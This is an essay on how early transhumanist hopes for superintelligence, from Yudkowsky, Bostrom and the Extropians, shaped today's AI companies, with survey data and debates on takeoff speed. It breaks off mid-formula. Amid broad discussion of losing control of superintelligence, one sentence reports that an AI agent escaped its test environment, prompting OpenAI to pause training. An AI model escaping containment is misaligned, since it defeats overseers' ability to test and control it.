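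The doubt that finally mattered seemed minor to Eliezer Yudkowsky at the time. In 2000, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He had an easy answer, because his theory implied that if life was meaningless, nothing was right, including respecting people's preferences. But those people would have a reason to support a rival project, and he could not bear the thought of people fighting over the singularity. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and presumably did not want to die.

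So he started working out a fallback morality for an AI that failed to discover one for itself. A summary of another of the essays, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, calls this plan "a line of retreat". The plan let him reconsider his views on morality gradually. Working on it also forced him to ask how anyone would write a morality into a program, a question he hadn't needed to ask under his old theory. By 2001, when he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, he accepted that a superintelligence would not necessarily be kind.

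Even then, he wanted to start writing code. In late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 proposals, saw what they would have done if anyone could have built them, and gave up the idea of going ahead with what he knew. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) compares his earlier self to a teenager who knows about car accidents but does not wear a seat belt. In his arguments he had acknowledged the risk, but he had never felt that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He had also reasoned that his project was the best available, and he now saw that it could be the best and still kill everyone. He decided to say that he did not yet know how to build the machine, though he expected to lose status by admitting it, since AI researchers admire people who are ready to write code.

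Some readers of the essay disagreed with that lesson. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in the comments that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected safety to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so he thought a group that solved safety first was unlikely to build that AI before others did. Another reader replied that there is no point in building it faster unless you know the result will be good.

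Most of this history comes from essays that Yudkowsky wrote six to twelve years after the events. He warned that he did not trust his reconstruction of his 1997 argument, and said that reading his old work was too painful. He wrote the essays to reach people who were trying to build AI and had clever reasons for ignoring safety. The emails support his account on the main points, but he says in the essays that he believed much the same in 2000 as in 1997, while the 1998 email shows that he had already stopped assuming that ethical machines would spare people. This suggests that he saw the danger four years before he changed his plans.

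### The affective death spiral

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) traced his error to his admiration for intelligence. His parents used to tell him that experience mattered more than intelligence, often when they were doing something ill-advised, and he concluded that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. In the comments he agreed that he had come to value intelligence for its own sake. At one point he believed that not even the speed of light would limit a superintelligence. When somebody told him that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he took this as another attempt to play down intelligence.

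He had described the general pattern a year earlier in *Affective Death Spirals* (2007). It begins with the halo effect, people's tendency to think better of everything about a person or thing once they notice one good quality. An attractive person seems more honest, for example, and may then seem more attractive. Normally the effect fades. But if people like an idea enough, they look for new ways to apply it. Each apparent success makes them like it more, which makes the next good claim about it easier to believe.

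Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split other atoms. The reaction dies away if each split causes fewer than one more on average, and grows if it causes more than one. Suppose each unit of enthusiasm leads someone to accept further favorable claims that add half a unit. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds 2. If each unit adds another 0.9, the total approaches 10, and if each adds one or more, the total grows without limit.

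Nobody has measured such a number for believers in superintelligence, and the essay offers the chain reaction only as a metaphor. Still, the idea of superintelligence seems unusually likely to set off a spiral. Its admirers can add almost any benefit to the list by saying that something so clever would find a way, whereas admirers of a tonic that cures upset stomachs would need some further story to credit it with ending war. Yudkowsky could add benefits even more easily because, as *My Best and Worst Mistake* (2008) explains, he had refused to define intelligence. He had seen AI researchers define it as something simple, such as logical reasoning, build that, and announce success. He wanted "something powerful enough to take stars apart for raw material", and that notion was too loose to rule out much.

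Yudkowsky also blamed a double standard. When people like a belief, they ask whether they are allowed to hold it, but when they dislike one, they ask whether they are forced to. His younger self was very good at finding flaws in other people's arguments. He thought he would have found the flaw in his own if he had attacked it equally hard.

None of this can show that a hope is false. In the 2016 interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist Horgan asked Yudkowsky why it was wrong to call the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying to forecast facts "by psychoanalyzing people". Some people will be escapist whether or not machines can improve themselves without limit, so their escapism is little evidence about the machines. The same must apply to Yudkowsky's diagnosis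 of himself. Having been in a spiral is a good reason to recheck each belief, but some may turn out to be right.

His method for checking them appears in a summary of *Resist the Happy Death Spiral*, an essay from December 2007. It advises people to split the great idea into parts and treat every additional claim as a burden that needs its own support. They should think about how each result would come about, avoid going back over the evidence they already have, and take no pleasure in a claim merely because nobody can prove it wrong. Hunting for faults until the good feeling goes away does not help, because that search is biased too.

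In the interview, Horgan asked whether Yudkowsky had a chance of becoming "a superintelligent cyborg". Yudkowsky asked why Horgan had added the word "cyborg".

### Ten benefits at once

Yudkowsky's objection to the cyborg rests on the rule that two things can never be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. People easily break this rule, even when forecasting is their job. His example was a 1982 experiment with experts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the probability of a complete breakdown in US–Soviet relations. Another estimated the probability of both such a breakdown and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure. Adding the invasion made the story more convincing, even though an extra condition could only lower its probability.

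The early lists of what superintelligence would bring were long. Suppose someone thinks that each of ten benefits is 80 per cent likely, and that getting one doesn't affect the chance of getting another. The probability of getting all ten is then 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. Someone who checked the items one by one and felt confident about each could easily miss how unlikely the whole list was.

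A believer can reply that the benefits are not independent, because they all depend on a safe superintelligence. If it arrives, it brings nearly all of them. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of arriving, and that each benefit is then 95 per cent likely. The chance of getting all ten is 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 30 per cent.

| | Ten independent benefits, 80% each | One shared condition at 50%, then 95% each |
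|---|---|---|
| Chance of any particular benefit | 80% | 47.5% |
| Chance of all ten | about 11% | about 30% |
| Average number that arrive | 8 | 4.75 |
| Chance of none | about 1 in 10 million | about 50% |

The reply is somewhat persuasive. The complete list is nearly three times as likely in the second case, even though each item on it is less likely. But the believer's hopes now depend almost entirely on one event, with an even chance that none of them come true. The complete list also can never be more likely than the condition it depends on, and that condition may have several parts. If there is a 70 per cent chance that superintelligence comes, and a 70 per cent chance that it is then safe, the chance of both is only 49 per cent.

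The assumption that each benefit is 95 per cent likely once a safe superintelligence exists matters even more. If the likelihood is only 80 per cent, the chance of all ten falls from 30 per cent to about 5. A death spiral would probably inflate the 95 per cent figure, because it measures how much the admired thing can do. The likelihood is also unlikely to be the same for every benefit, since a machine that had mastered biology might end disease and ageing but do little about tyranny.

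### What would a good future contain?

Yudkowsky had been wrong about the goals a superintelligence would have. Bostrom's warning about a false utopia concerns a different mistake, that people may be wrong about what they want themselves. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could then do lasting harm, so Bostrom advised care about what to wish for "because we might get it". He still thought people would probably have to take the gamble one day, because he expected somebody to develop superintelligence sooner or later if it was feasible.

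Judging claims one at a time only partly protects against this. An end to danger and an end to work each sound good, but a world without danger or work might leave people with little to do. Fun theory is Yudkowsky's attempt to say what a good future would contain. He published the first version, *Singularity Fun Theory*, in January 2002, some months before he gave up on his plans.

Yudkowsky began by asking whether immortals would eventually run out of problems and get bored. He thought intelligence opened up new problems faster than it used them up. Smarter minds do get bored faster, because they see sooner that two problems are really the same. Solving a Rubik's Cube for the first time is a deep puzzle, but solving another scrambled cube is routine, and a transhuman might find even a four-dimensional version routine. But humans, who quickly tire of puzzles that would occupy an ape for years,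 have many more puzzles of their own that no ape could understand.

He therefore proposed that people could have fun forever by working on new, complicated problems that they cared about and finding satisfaction at each stage as well as at the end. He rejected the shortcut of stimulating the brain's pleasure centre directly. He admitted that he could not prove mathematically that the supply of problems grows fast enough, so his argument depends heavily on a single comparison between apes and people.

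Yudkowsky found kindness harder to preserve. In a perfectly safe world nobody can save a loved one's life, and people may be able to do little for each other that they could not do for themselves. One of his suggestions was to help your partner conquer a kingdom in the online game *EverQuest*. But the help means little unless your partner wants the kingdom badly enough to be unhappy without it, so a good future might have to include some "managed unhappiness". He was not sure that it should, and hoped for a more elegant solution. This is at least a concrete candidate for the kind of loss Bostrom left unspecified, because people who wish for an end to danger rarely think about what would happen to courage or gratitude.

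Yudkowsky later declared this version obsolete and replaced it with a series of essays on the forum LessWrong, including *Complex Novelty*, *Sensual Experience* and *Living By Your Own Strength*, all posted within three days in December 2008. The last title reflects a change in what he wanted from the machine. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He argued that people are happier when they steer their own lives. He pictured a beneficial superintelligence setting up a world with better rules and then fading into the background. This was far from asking whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater.

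The Decoder's *AGI could end humanity in more subtle ways* reports on a later book by Bostrom about whether life might be rather hollow if machines did everything. He told an interviewer that such a superintelligence would undermine much of what people now see as the point of human existence, but he remained optimistic.

### What they kept and what they lost

Yudkowsky is now one of the best-known pessimists about AI. He is a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. The encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists among his works *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his bestseller with Nate Soares. He told Horgan that good outcomes were possible but would take hard work that the key people might have no immediate incentive to do. He had also stopped using the word "singularity" because it was too ambiguous.

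Eliezer Yudkowsky reversed only one premise behind his old hopes, that a superintelligence would want to help. In a postscript to *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he wrote that he still saw intelligence as "the lever that lifts worlds", except that he now thought of it as subject to physics. A superintelligence might travel faster than light if the laws of nature allowed it, "and if not, then not". He fears that a superintelligence could kill everyone for much the same reason he once hoped it could end death, which is that he thinks it would be enormously capable. His change of mind is therefore a good warning against assuming that a superintelligence will be kind, but it is very weak evidence about what a kind one could deliver, because he never seriously doubted its abilities.

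One reader of the 2008 essays asked how far these gross failures had lowered Yudkowsky's confidence in his current thinking, and said he still wrote like someone who had never had to admit such a failure. The question was fair, because fear might reinforce itself as enthusiasm does. The remedy would presumably be the same, to check each frightening claim separately.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who does not share Yudkowsky's alarm, agreed in his answer to a list of Yudkowsky's premises that AIs are not "automatically nice". But some believers still hoped that greater intelligence would make AIs moral. Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, argues that people have become better because they have become smarter, and that AIs, without humanity's animal heritage, will become wiser and more moral still. Unlike the young Yudkowsky, Hall does not assume that there is a Meaning of Life for every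 mind to discover, but he does assume that the trend will carry over from people, who evolved to live in groups and depend on one another, to machines that may have no such history.

For others the loss was personal. *Varieties of Doom*, a later essay on the ways AI might go wrong, counts missing out on the promised future as one of them, under the heading "Not Getting Immortalist Luxury Gay Space Communism". It says the old quest to defeat death had always driven the LessWrong community more than any wish for flying cars or superpowers, and that the enemy in the community's stories is time. Some people who grew up with transhumanism write about it as if in mourning, and miss being able to look forward to the future without fearing it. Others still want everything they wanted before, and see a safe superintelligence as the quickest way to get it, if anyone can make one.

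## How did the hopes reach today's AI companies and the public?

The early communities had little money, and few of their members were building AI. Between 2006 and 2015, a series of conferences, a few rich investors and one book brought their ideas to people who had money or were building it. The surviving documents make it fairly clear who met whom and who paid. They also show how the fear of superintelligence reached the companies, but there is less evidence of how the hopes did.

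### From the summits to DeepMind

In May 2006 the Singularity Institute helped to organise the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University. Kurzweil, Bostrom, Drexler, More and Yudkowsky spoke, and so did sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who became one of the Institute's main donors, also spoke. The Institute held a summit every year until 2012.

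Shane Legg, who told Yudkowsky in 2008 that nobody could solve safety without a concrete design, came from the same circles. Around 2000 he worked for Goertzel's AI company, Webmind. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, credits Goertzel and a colleague with coining the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Goertzel says Legg suggested the term to him. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security. Legg later wrote a doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, for which the Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize.

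In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at that year's summit and met Thiel at a party at his house, where Hassabis talked to him about chess. Thiel's fund became DeepMind's first large investor. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, also invested. He had started to worry about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

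In February 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed giving him credit because Yudkowsky by then wanted the companies to stop, but Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI at least.

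This doesn't show that the investors were paying for an end to disease and death. Hassabis's slogan for DeepMind was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The slogan combines two premises of the early hopes, that intelligence produces technology and that the great problems are technical. He may have got the idea from the same people Legg did, but he had been interested in AI since he programmed computer games as a teenager and could easily have come up with it himself.

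### Bostrom's book, OpenAI and Anthropic

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached many more people than the summits did. It was a dense book of philosophy, and The New Yorker thought it a curious book to find among the best-sellers. Fisher and Severini write in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that it hugely influenced what elites thought about the danger. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter. He also gave $10 million to study the problem, according to *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction adapted from the book. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, written to help donors choose causes, singles out Bostrom's argument that people might lose control of advanced AI.

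Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from February 2015, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that such a machine could be dangerous without being evil if, like Bostrom's paperclip machine, it simply did not care about people.

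The hopes appear in Altman's second post, which was mainly about regulation. He wrote it less than ten months before the launch of OpenAI, where he later became chief executive. He saw "an obvious upside case" in which superintelligence solved many of humanity's serious problems, but he did not think it was the default. In another good case, it would help people upload themselves and "live forever in computers". He thanked several people for reading drafts, among them Luke Muehlhauser, then head of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and "especially" Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The post is the best single piece of evidence that the hopes passed from the mailing lists to the companies.

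OpenAI also had a more ordinary motive. In May 2015, in an email that became public through a lawsuit, Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Fisher and Severini point out that Vinge described this kind of reasoning in 1993: anyone who believes superhuman machines are coming has a strong reason to want to be first. Some people trace Musk's decision to help start OpenAI to a January 2015 conference on AI risk in Puerto Rico, but the evidence is weak.

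When the founders announced OpenAI that December, their backers, including Musk and Thiel, had pledged $1 billion. The announcement promised much less than the early lists had. The founders wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage it. In an interview that Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes, Altman said AI should be about "individual empowerment" and freely available to everyone, so that no single entity became a million times more powerful than any human. In a reply on the Future of Life Institute's website, the blogger Scott Alexander objected that the founders were discussing who would "use" a superintelligence as if it were a microwave. He thought people had no right to expect that anybody would have usable control over the first one.

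Anthropic's founders were just as restrained. Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and announced their new company in May 2021, with $124 million from investors led by Tallinn. They said they wanted to make AI systems more reliable and easier to steer.

The companies made larger promises as they grew. In a 2023 post on governing superintelligence, OpenAI's leaders justified building it despite the risks by saying that it would lead to a "much better world than what we can imagine today", and that trying to stop it would itself be risky and difficult.

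Fisher and Severini argue that the Singularitarian movement profoundly influenced how experts think about AGI, even after the movement went out of fashion. They rely mainly on similarities between the arguments, which are weaker evidence than an investment or a note of thanks, since plenty of people who never heard of the Extropians have hoped that science would cure every disease. The vocabulary is better evidence. Altman opened *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Anyone who writes that has very likely read Vinge, or someone who had read him. Clark (2025) soon sent the opening, under the title *The Gentle Singularity*, to an email group named after the Extropians.

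### Which hopes survived

In his essay, Altman expected systems that could work out novel insights to arrive in 2026, and perhaps robots that could do useful physical work in 2027. The policy writer James Pethokoukis, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, points to the feedback loops behind this forecast. AI improves research, which produces better AI and better robots, which then build the infrastructure for more powerful AI. This extends Good's intelligence explosion to include physical production. Altman thought that people would still love their families and swim in lakes, but that intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s, and that people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin to colonise space the next.

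Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that nearly 600,000 people have read Altman's essay and summarizes its thesis as "AI is all upside". That summary is unfair, because Altman also expected whole classes of jobs to disappear and said that people had to solve the problem of making AI do what they want. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a better criticism in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He complains that Altman is trying to convince people that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be. Altman himself wrote in 2015 that the good outcome was not the default.

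In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) promises "a future where everyone can have an excellent life" and writes that much of what people have dreamed about in science fiction could become real, though he adds that none of it is guaranteed. TechRadar found the language much softer than in 2025. The softer tone did not last, and in July Fortune (2026) reported that Altman was thinking, for the first time in more than a decade, about what would come after superintelligence.

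In June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out three goals for the company in *Built for broad benefit*: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. The table compares these statements, and a few by other leaders, with what Yudkowsky and Bostrom hoped for between 2001 and 2003.

| Hope | 2001–2003 | Company leaders, 2025–2026 |
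|---|---|---|
| Curing disease | Yes | Yes |
| Ending poverty | Yes | Yes, as "universal prosperity" |
| Ending ageing and death | Yes | Longer, healthier lives |
| Reviving the frozen dead | Yes (Bostrom) | Not mentioned |
| Uploading | Yes | Not mentioned; links between brains and computers instead |
| Moral wisdom from the machine | Yes | No; people should decide what matters |
| Rescue from other catastrophes | Yes, mainly from nanotechnology | Help against cyberattacks and engineered diseases |
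| Faster economic growth | A minor hope | A main goal |
| National security | No | Yes |

Of the earlier hopes, curing disease has lasted best. In a 2025 interview that Belsunces Gonçalves quotes, Hassabis hoped that AGI would cure terrible diseases, bring "much healthier and longer lifespans" and find new sources of energy, after which people would colonise the galaxy. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) also stays close to the earlier lists of hopes. OpenAI's plans for 2026 are more modest on this point. Altman and Pachocki offer help with "caring for an aging parent" but do not promise an end to ageing.

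Uploading disappeared from the leaders' public promises fairly late. Goertzel still promised it in his *Cosmist Manifesto* of 2010, where people who chose to leave biology behind would have an indefinite lifespan, and Altman mentioned it in 2015. Altman and others probably still hold some of the old hopes but have learned that these sound strange in a company announcement. In 2018 Altman joined the waiting list of a start-up that planned to preserve brains, and told *MIT Technology Review* that he assumed his own would be uploaded. He has also put $180 million into a company that aims to add ten years to healthy human life.

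Yudkowsky had called the hope for moral wisdom his ultimate reason for being a Singularitarian, but Altman and Pachocki do not want systems "that replace human judgment about what matters". They expect deciding what is worth doing to be a key long-term role for people. Their plan is safer, and most readers will find it more attractive. But if people are as confused about ethics as Yudkowsky thought, the plan will leave them confused and give them much more powerful tools.

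Economic growth was already one of the hopes that Yudkowsky described among Singularitarians. It was the most modest of them, but it has become a main goal at the AI companies. Sharing the benefits is also a larger theme now. Altman thinks governments may need new economic models so that everyone can take part. This addresses Bostrom's worry that the builders of superintelligence might be selfish, but it leaves the solution to governments.

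The main new hope is national security. The early communities expected superintelligence to affect humanity as a whole, and many of their members disliked governments. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, lists strengthening "our national security" among the things AI is already doing, along with scientific discovery and treatments for disease. This differs from hoping for a cure for cancer, because other countries cannot share in one country's security advantage.

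### A proposal to limit superintelligence

In the same post, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. This differs sharply from Yudkowsky's position in 1998, when his dedication to superintelligence did not depend on whether people survived.

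They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance every time has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but the score does not show where human level lies. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models were better than people at guessing the next word, though those models were far from superintelligent.

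Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right that it would not yet stop anybody from doing anything, but a rising limit could still matter if every rise had to wait for evidence.

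One reason to take the proposal seriously is that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from its test environment, and said the pause had hurt it competitively. But there are also reasons for doubt. When Fortune (2026) covered an OpenAI policy paper in April, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI liked the paper's ideas on auditing but pointed to company executives' support for lobbying against strict rules. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, thought the whole thing read like satire. He also reports that Amodei called for a "speed limit" on the same day, and that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

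The proposal would change which hopes could be met soon. Most of the early writers counted on an intellect with almost no upper bound. Under a limit set relative to human abilities, cheaper goods and better medicines might arrive early, but anything that needs a vastly superior mind would have to wait until someone showed that such a mind was safe.

### How many people share the hopes

People who work at AI companies expect far more from AI than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. Of the staff who responded, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5 per cent of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then.

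A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports a sample of 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, questioned in August 2026. The researchers also fed each person's answers into an economic model. The median public respondent's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4 per cent in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1 per cent. If these rates lasted, the economy would double in about 13 years at the first and in less than four and a half at the second. Even the public's figure is about twice the usual American rate, though the respondents did not forecast growth themselves and might have been surprised by the number.

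The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today, and both linked AI doing more of their own work to higher unemployment. They disagreed mostly about how fast AI will improve and how much time it saves. Staff are worth listening to because they see the newest models first, but there is reason for caution because they chose to work at an AI company and many own shares. The question was also about what AI will be capable of, and a Nobel-level discovery could leave most people's lives unchanged for years.

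A larger survey, for Anthropic's first Public Record (2026), asked what people want from AI. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and the answers were weighted to match the population. Respondents picked their top three hopes from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's came first (48 per cent), followed by helping people with disabilities (36 per cent). Hopes that AI might replace human contact, for instance by reducing loneliness, came last. The most popular hope was also on the lists of 2001 to 2003, but the respondents who picked it did not necessarily expect it to come true.

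Of the same people, 64 per cent worried about job losses and 56 per cent about becoming dependent on AI for thinking. These figures are not comparable with the ones for hopes, because respondents could mark as many fears as they liked. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list, while 43 per cent trusted independent experts.

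The public is also wary in other polls. The Pew Research Center surveyed US adults and AI experts in 2024 and found that 56 per cent of the experts but only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years. In Elon University's *Poll*, US adults expected AI to do more harm than good over ten years to all 12 human abilities they were asked about, including social and emotional intelligence.

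Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* is based on interviews that an AI conducted with users of the company's Claude chatbot in 159 countries. Some of them held hopes and fears together. An Israeli lawyer, for example, saved time by using AI to review contracts but was afraid of losing the ability to read them without it. The study cannot show how common any view is, because the participants were all Claude users who volunteered.

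### Deep hype

Fortune (2025) reported in March that many researchers saw company leaders' claims about imminent superhuman AI as marketing spin, and that such predictions helped to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. Grba (2025) adds in *Insidious Imaginaries* that ideas like AGI and the singularity are so vague that almost any claim about them can be accepted.

Belsunces Gonçalves develops this complaint into a theory of "deep hype". Ordinary hype is about a product that will soon exist, and investors leave when the product disappoints. Deep hype can continue indefinitely because the transformation of civilisation it promises has no set date. He identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain it. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy,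 relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

He thinks that investors like the uncertainty about what AGI will do. A new insulin can only treat diabetes, and if it fails, its makers have little else to offer. AGI might do anything, so each investor can imagine a different use for it, and its promoters can change the promise without giving up the project. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, Altman has said that the world would go on mostly as before after AGI, while also promising abundance. In April 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest private funding round by any technology start-up.

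Some evidence fits the theory well. In *Narrative power in the AI era*, Foundation Capital, a venture-capital firm with an interest in AI succeeding, candidly describes a "narrative problem" in 2025. AI had reached human level by the firm's own generous definition, so AI companies needed a new goal and began to talk about superintelligence. In *Our principles*, Altman explains that OpenAI's "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity" is why it buys huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small.

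That last remark also fits the simpler theory that Altman means what he writes. The hopes predate the investment. Extropians with a 50-copy magazine promised more than any company does now, and they had no investors to impress. Capital may explain why the hopes spread and which of them reached press releases, but not where they came from. Fisher and Severini quote Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who told Congress that people in policy circles often treat AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy while the engineers pursue it "as an entirely serious goal". The Anthropic survey suggests that she was right about the engineers.

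Company leaders have sometimes tried to lower expectations. When rumours spread in January 2025 that OpenAI was close to superintelligence, Altman told his followers to calm down, and the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain", as Fortune (2025) reported. Some of the promises can be checked. Altman's essay predicted that AI would produce novel insights in 2026, and in November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A year earlier, Belsunces Gonçalves had described AGI as "almost entirely speculative". His theory applies much better to the promise of universal prosperity, which has no date.

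It is also hard to think of anything Altman could say about AGI that would count against the theory, except that AGI will never matter. Belsunces Gonçalves counts promises of abundance as hype, but also warnings of extinction, because they make the technology seem powerful and its builders responsible. He treats near dates as a way to create urgency and distant dates as a way to avoid being held to account.

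Belsunces Gonçalves writes that the predicted dates often shift with funding cycles, but he does not compare the two. This would be easy to test by listing the leaders' forecasts and the funding rounds by date and checking whether the forecasts become more optimistic just before the companies need money. At least one case is suggestive. When Altman told a summit in India in early 2026 that early superintelligence might be a couple of years away, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* noted that OpenAI was in the middle of a funding round. But OpenAI raises money so often that almost any statement he makes will fall near a funding round.

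## Would greater intelligence be enough to solve the problems?

Company leaders' promises depend on the same premise as the early hopes, that enough intelligence can produce almost any technology and that the technology will solve the problems. The Extropians argued about this in September 1998, in the debate Hanson organised on Vinge's essay. Few participants doubted that machines would one day be cleverer than humans, but they disagreed about how much would change after that, and how quickly.

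### A surge or a singularity

Max More, the co-founder of *Extropy*, wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." He argued that an AI as intelligent as a person, however fast it ran, would still have to do experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and the cooperation of people and companies that worked at their usual pace. He thought a few such minds would hardly change the world. If millions of them worked together on science, he expected "impressively swift improvements" but no sudden break.

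Max More's evidence was that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly rose, because they first had to reorganise their work around the machines. He allowed that physical change might be quick if mature nanotechnology and robotics arrived before superintelligence. His opponents expected a superintelligence to invent nanotechnology almost at once, so they thought this exception would be the normal case. He could have answered that inventing nanotechnology would itself require experiments.

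More also made the weaker argument that humans have human-level intelligence and have not made themselves much cleverer, so there is little reason to expect AIs to do better. One answer is that programmers routinely copy software, change part of it and test whether the copy works better, which nobody can do with a brain.

Hanson argued that engineers make the easiest improvements first, and also that a one-time gain in ability brings only a one-time jump in output. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and grows by 3 per cent a year, and a new tool makes everybody 50 per cent more productive. Output jumps to 150, then keeps growing by 3 per cent a year. The growth rate stays higher only if the tools keep improving faster than before. Believers in an intelligence explosion think this would happen, because the tools would be improving themselves.

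In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson asked what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow explosively. Production needs many things, including land, energy, trained people and the approval of regulators. Making one of them much cheaper helps only a little, and the one that improves most slowly eventually limits how fast production can grow. Even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, customers would still have to pay for transporting it, which Hanson said was most of the price.

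He concluded that the technology would have to improve almost every form of capital so much that even the worst investment anyone made would pay very well. No technology had ever done this. He thought all new technologies together might do so in about a century and a half. Intelligence is a better candidate than electricity because almost every kind of work needs some of it, but it does not create more land.

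Hal Finney suggested during the debate that laboratories might one day produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that this had long been true, since there had always been more ideas than people could carry out.

The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what even a superintelligence could not do. It probably could not send signals faster than light. It also could not build a machine that copies unknown quantum states, because physicists showed in 1982, using only theory from the 1920s, that such a machine is impossible. Computer scientists have also proved that some well-defined problems have no efficient solution on an ordinary computer, so even modest examples would take impossibly long.

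Nielsen's examples refute Clemmensen's prediction that people would soon know everything knowable, but they give little reason to doubt more modest hopes. A problem can be intractable in general and still be manageable in the cases people care about. In simplified models of protein folding, no known method finds the best fold efficiently in every case. DeepMind's AlphaFold still learned to predict the shapes of many real proteins, because it only had to be right about proteins that occur in nature.

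Vinge once suggested that after the singularity people might achieve any goal they could state, provided that success could be objectively measured. He later accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain. He hoped for a slow transition, which he said would be "ever so much safer", but he still told More that he expected a very fast one, mainly because computers can run simulations faster than brains can. This is a good reply to More only where people understand something well enough to simulate it. Engineers test chip designs in simulation, but nobody can simulate a human body accurately enough to replace tests on patients.

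Vinge then offered the sceptics another argument, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Murphy's Counterpoint is that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold increase in hardware power would improve the software by the same amount, so a millionfold increase would bring only six times the improvement of a tenfold one.

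Vinge did not claim that this was true, but he suggested a sign to watch for. If programmers went on designing large systems piece by piece, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology, the singularity was probably coming. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that developers train on huge amounts of data and only partly understand, so by Vinge's test the evidence points toward the singularity. The test does not show how fast the transition would be.

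### One formula

Much of the disagreement about speed comes down to one number, the exponent *a* in this formula:

dI/dt = cIᵃ

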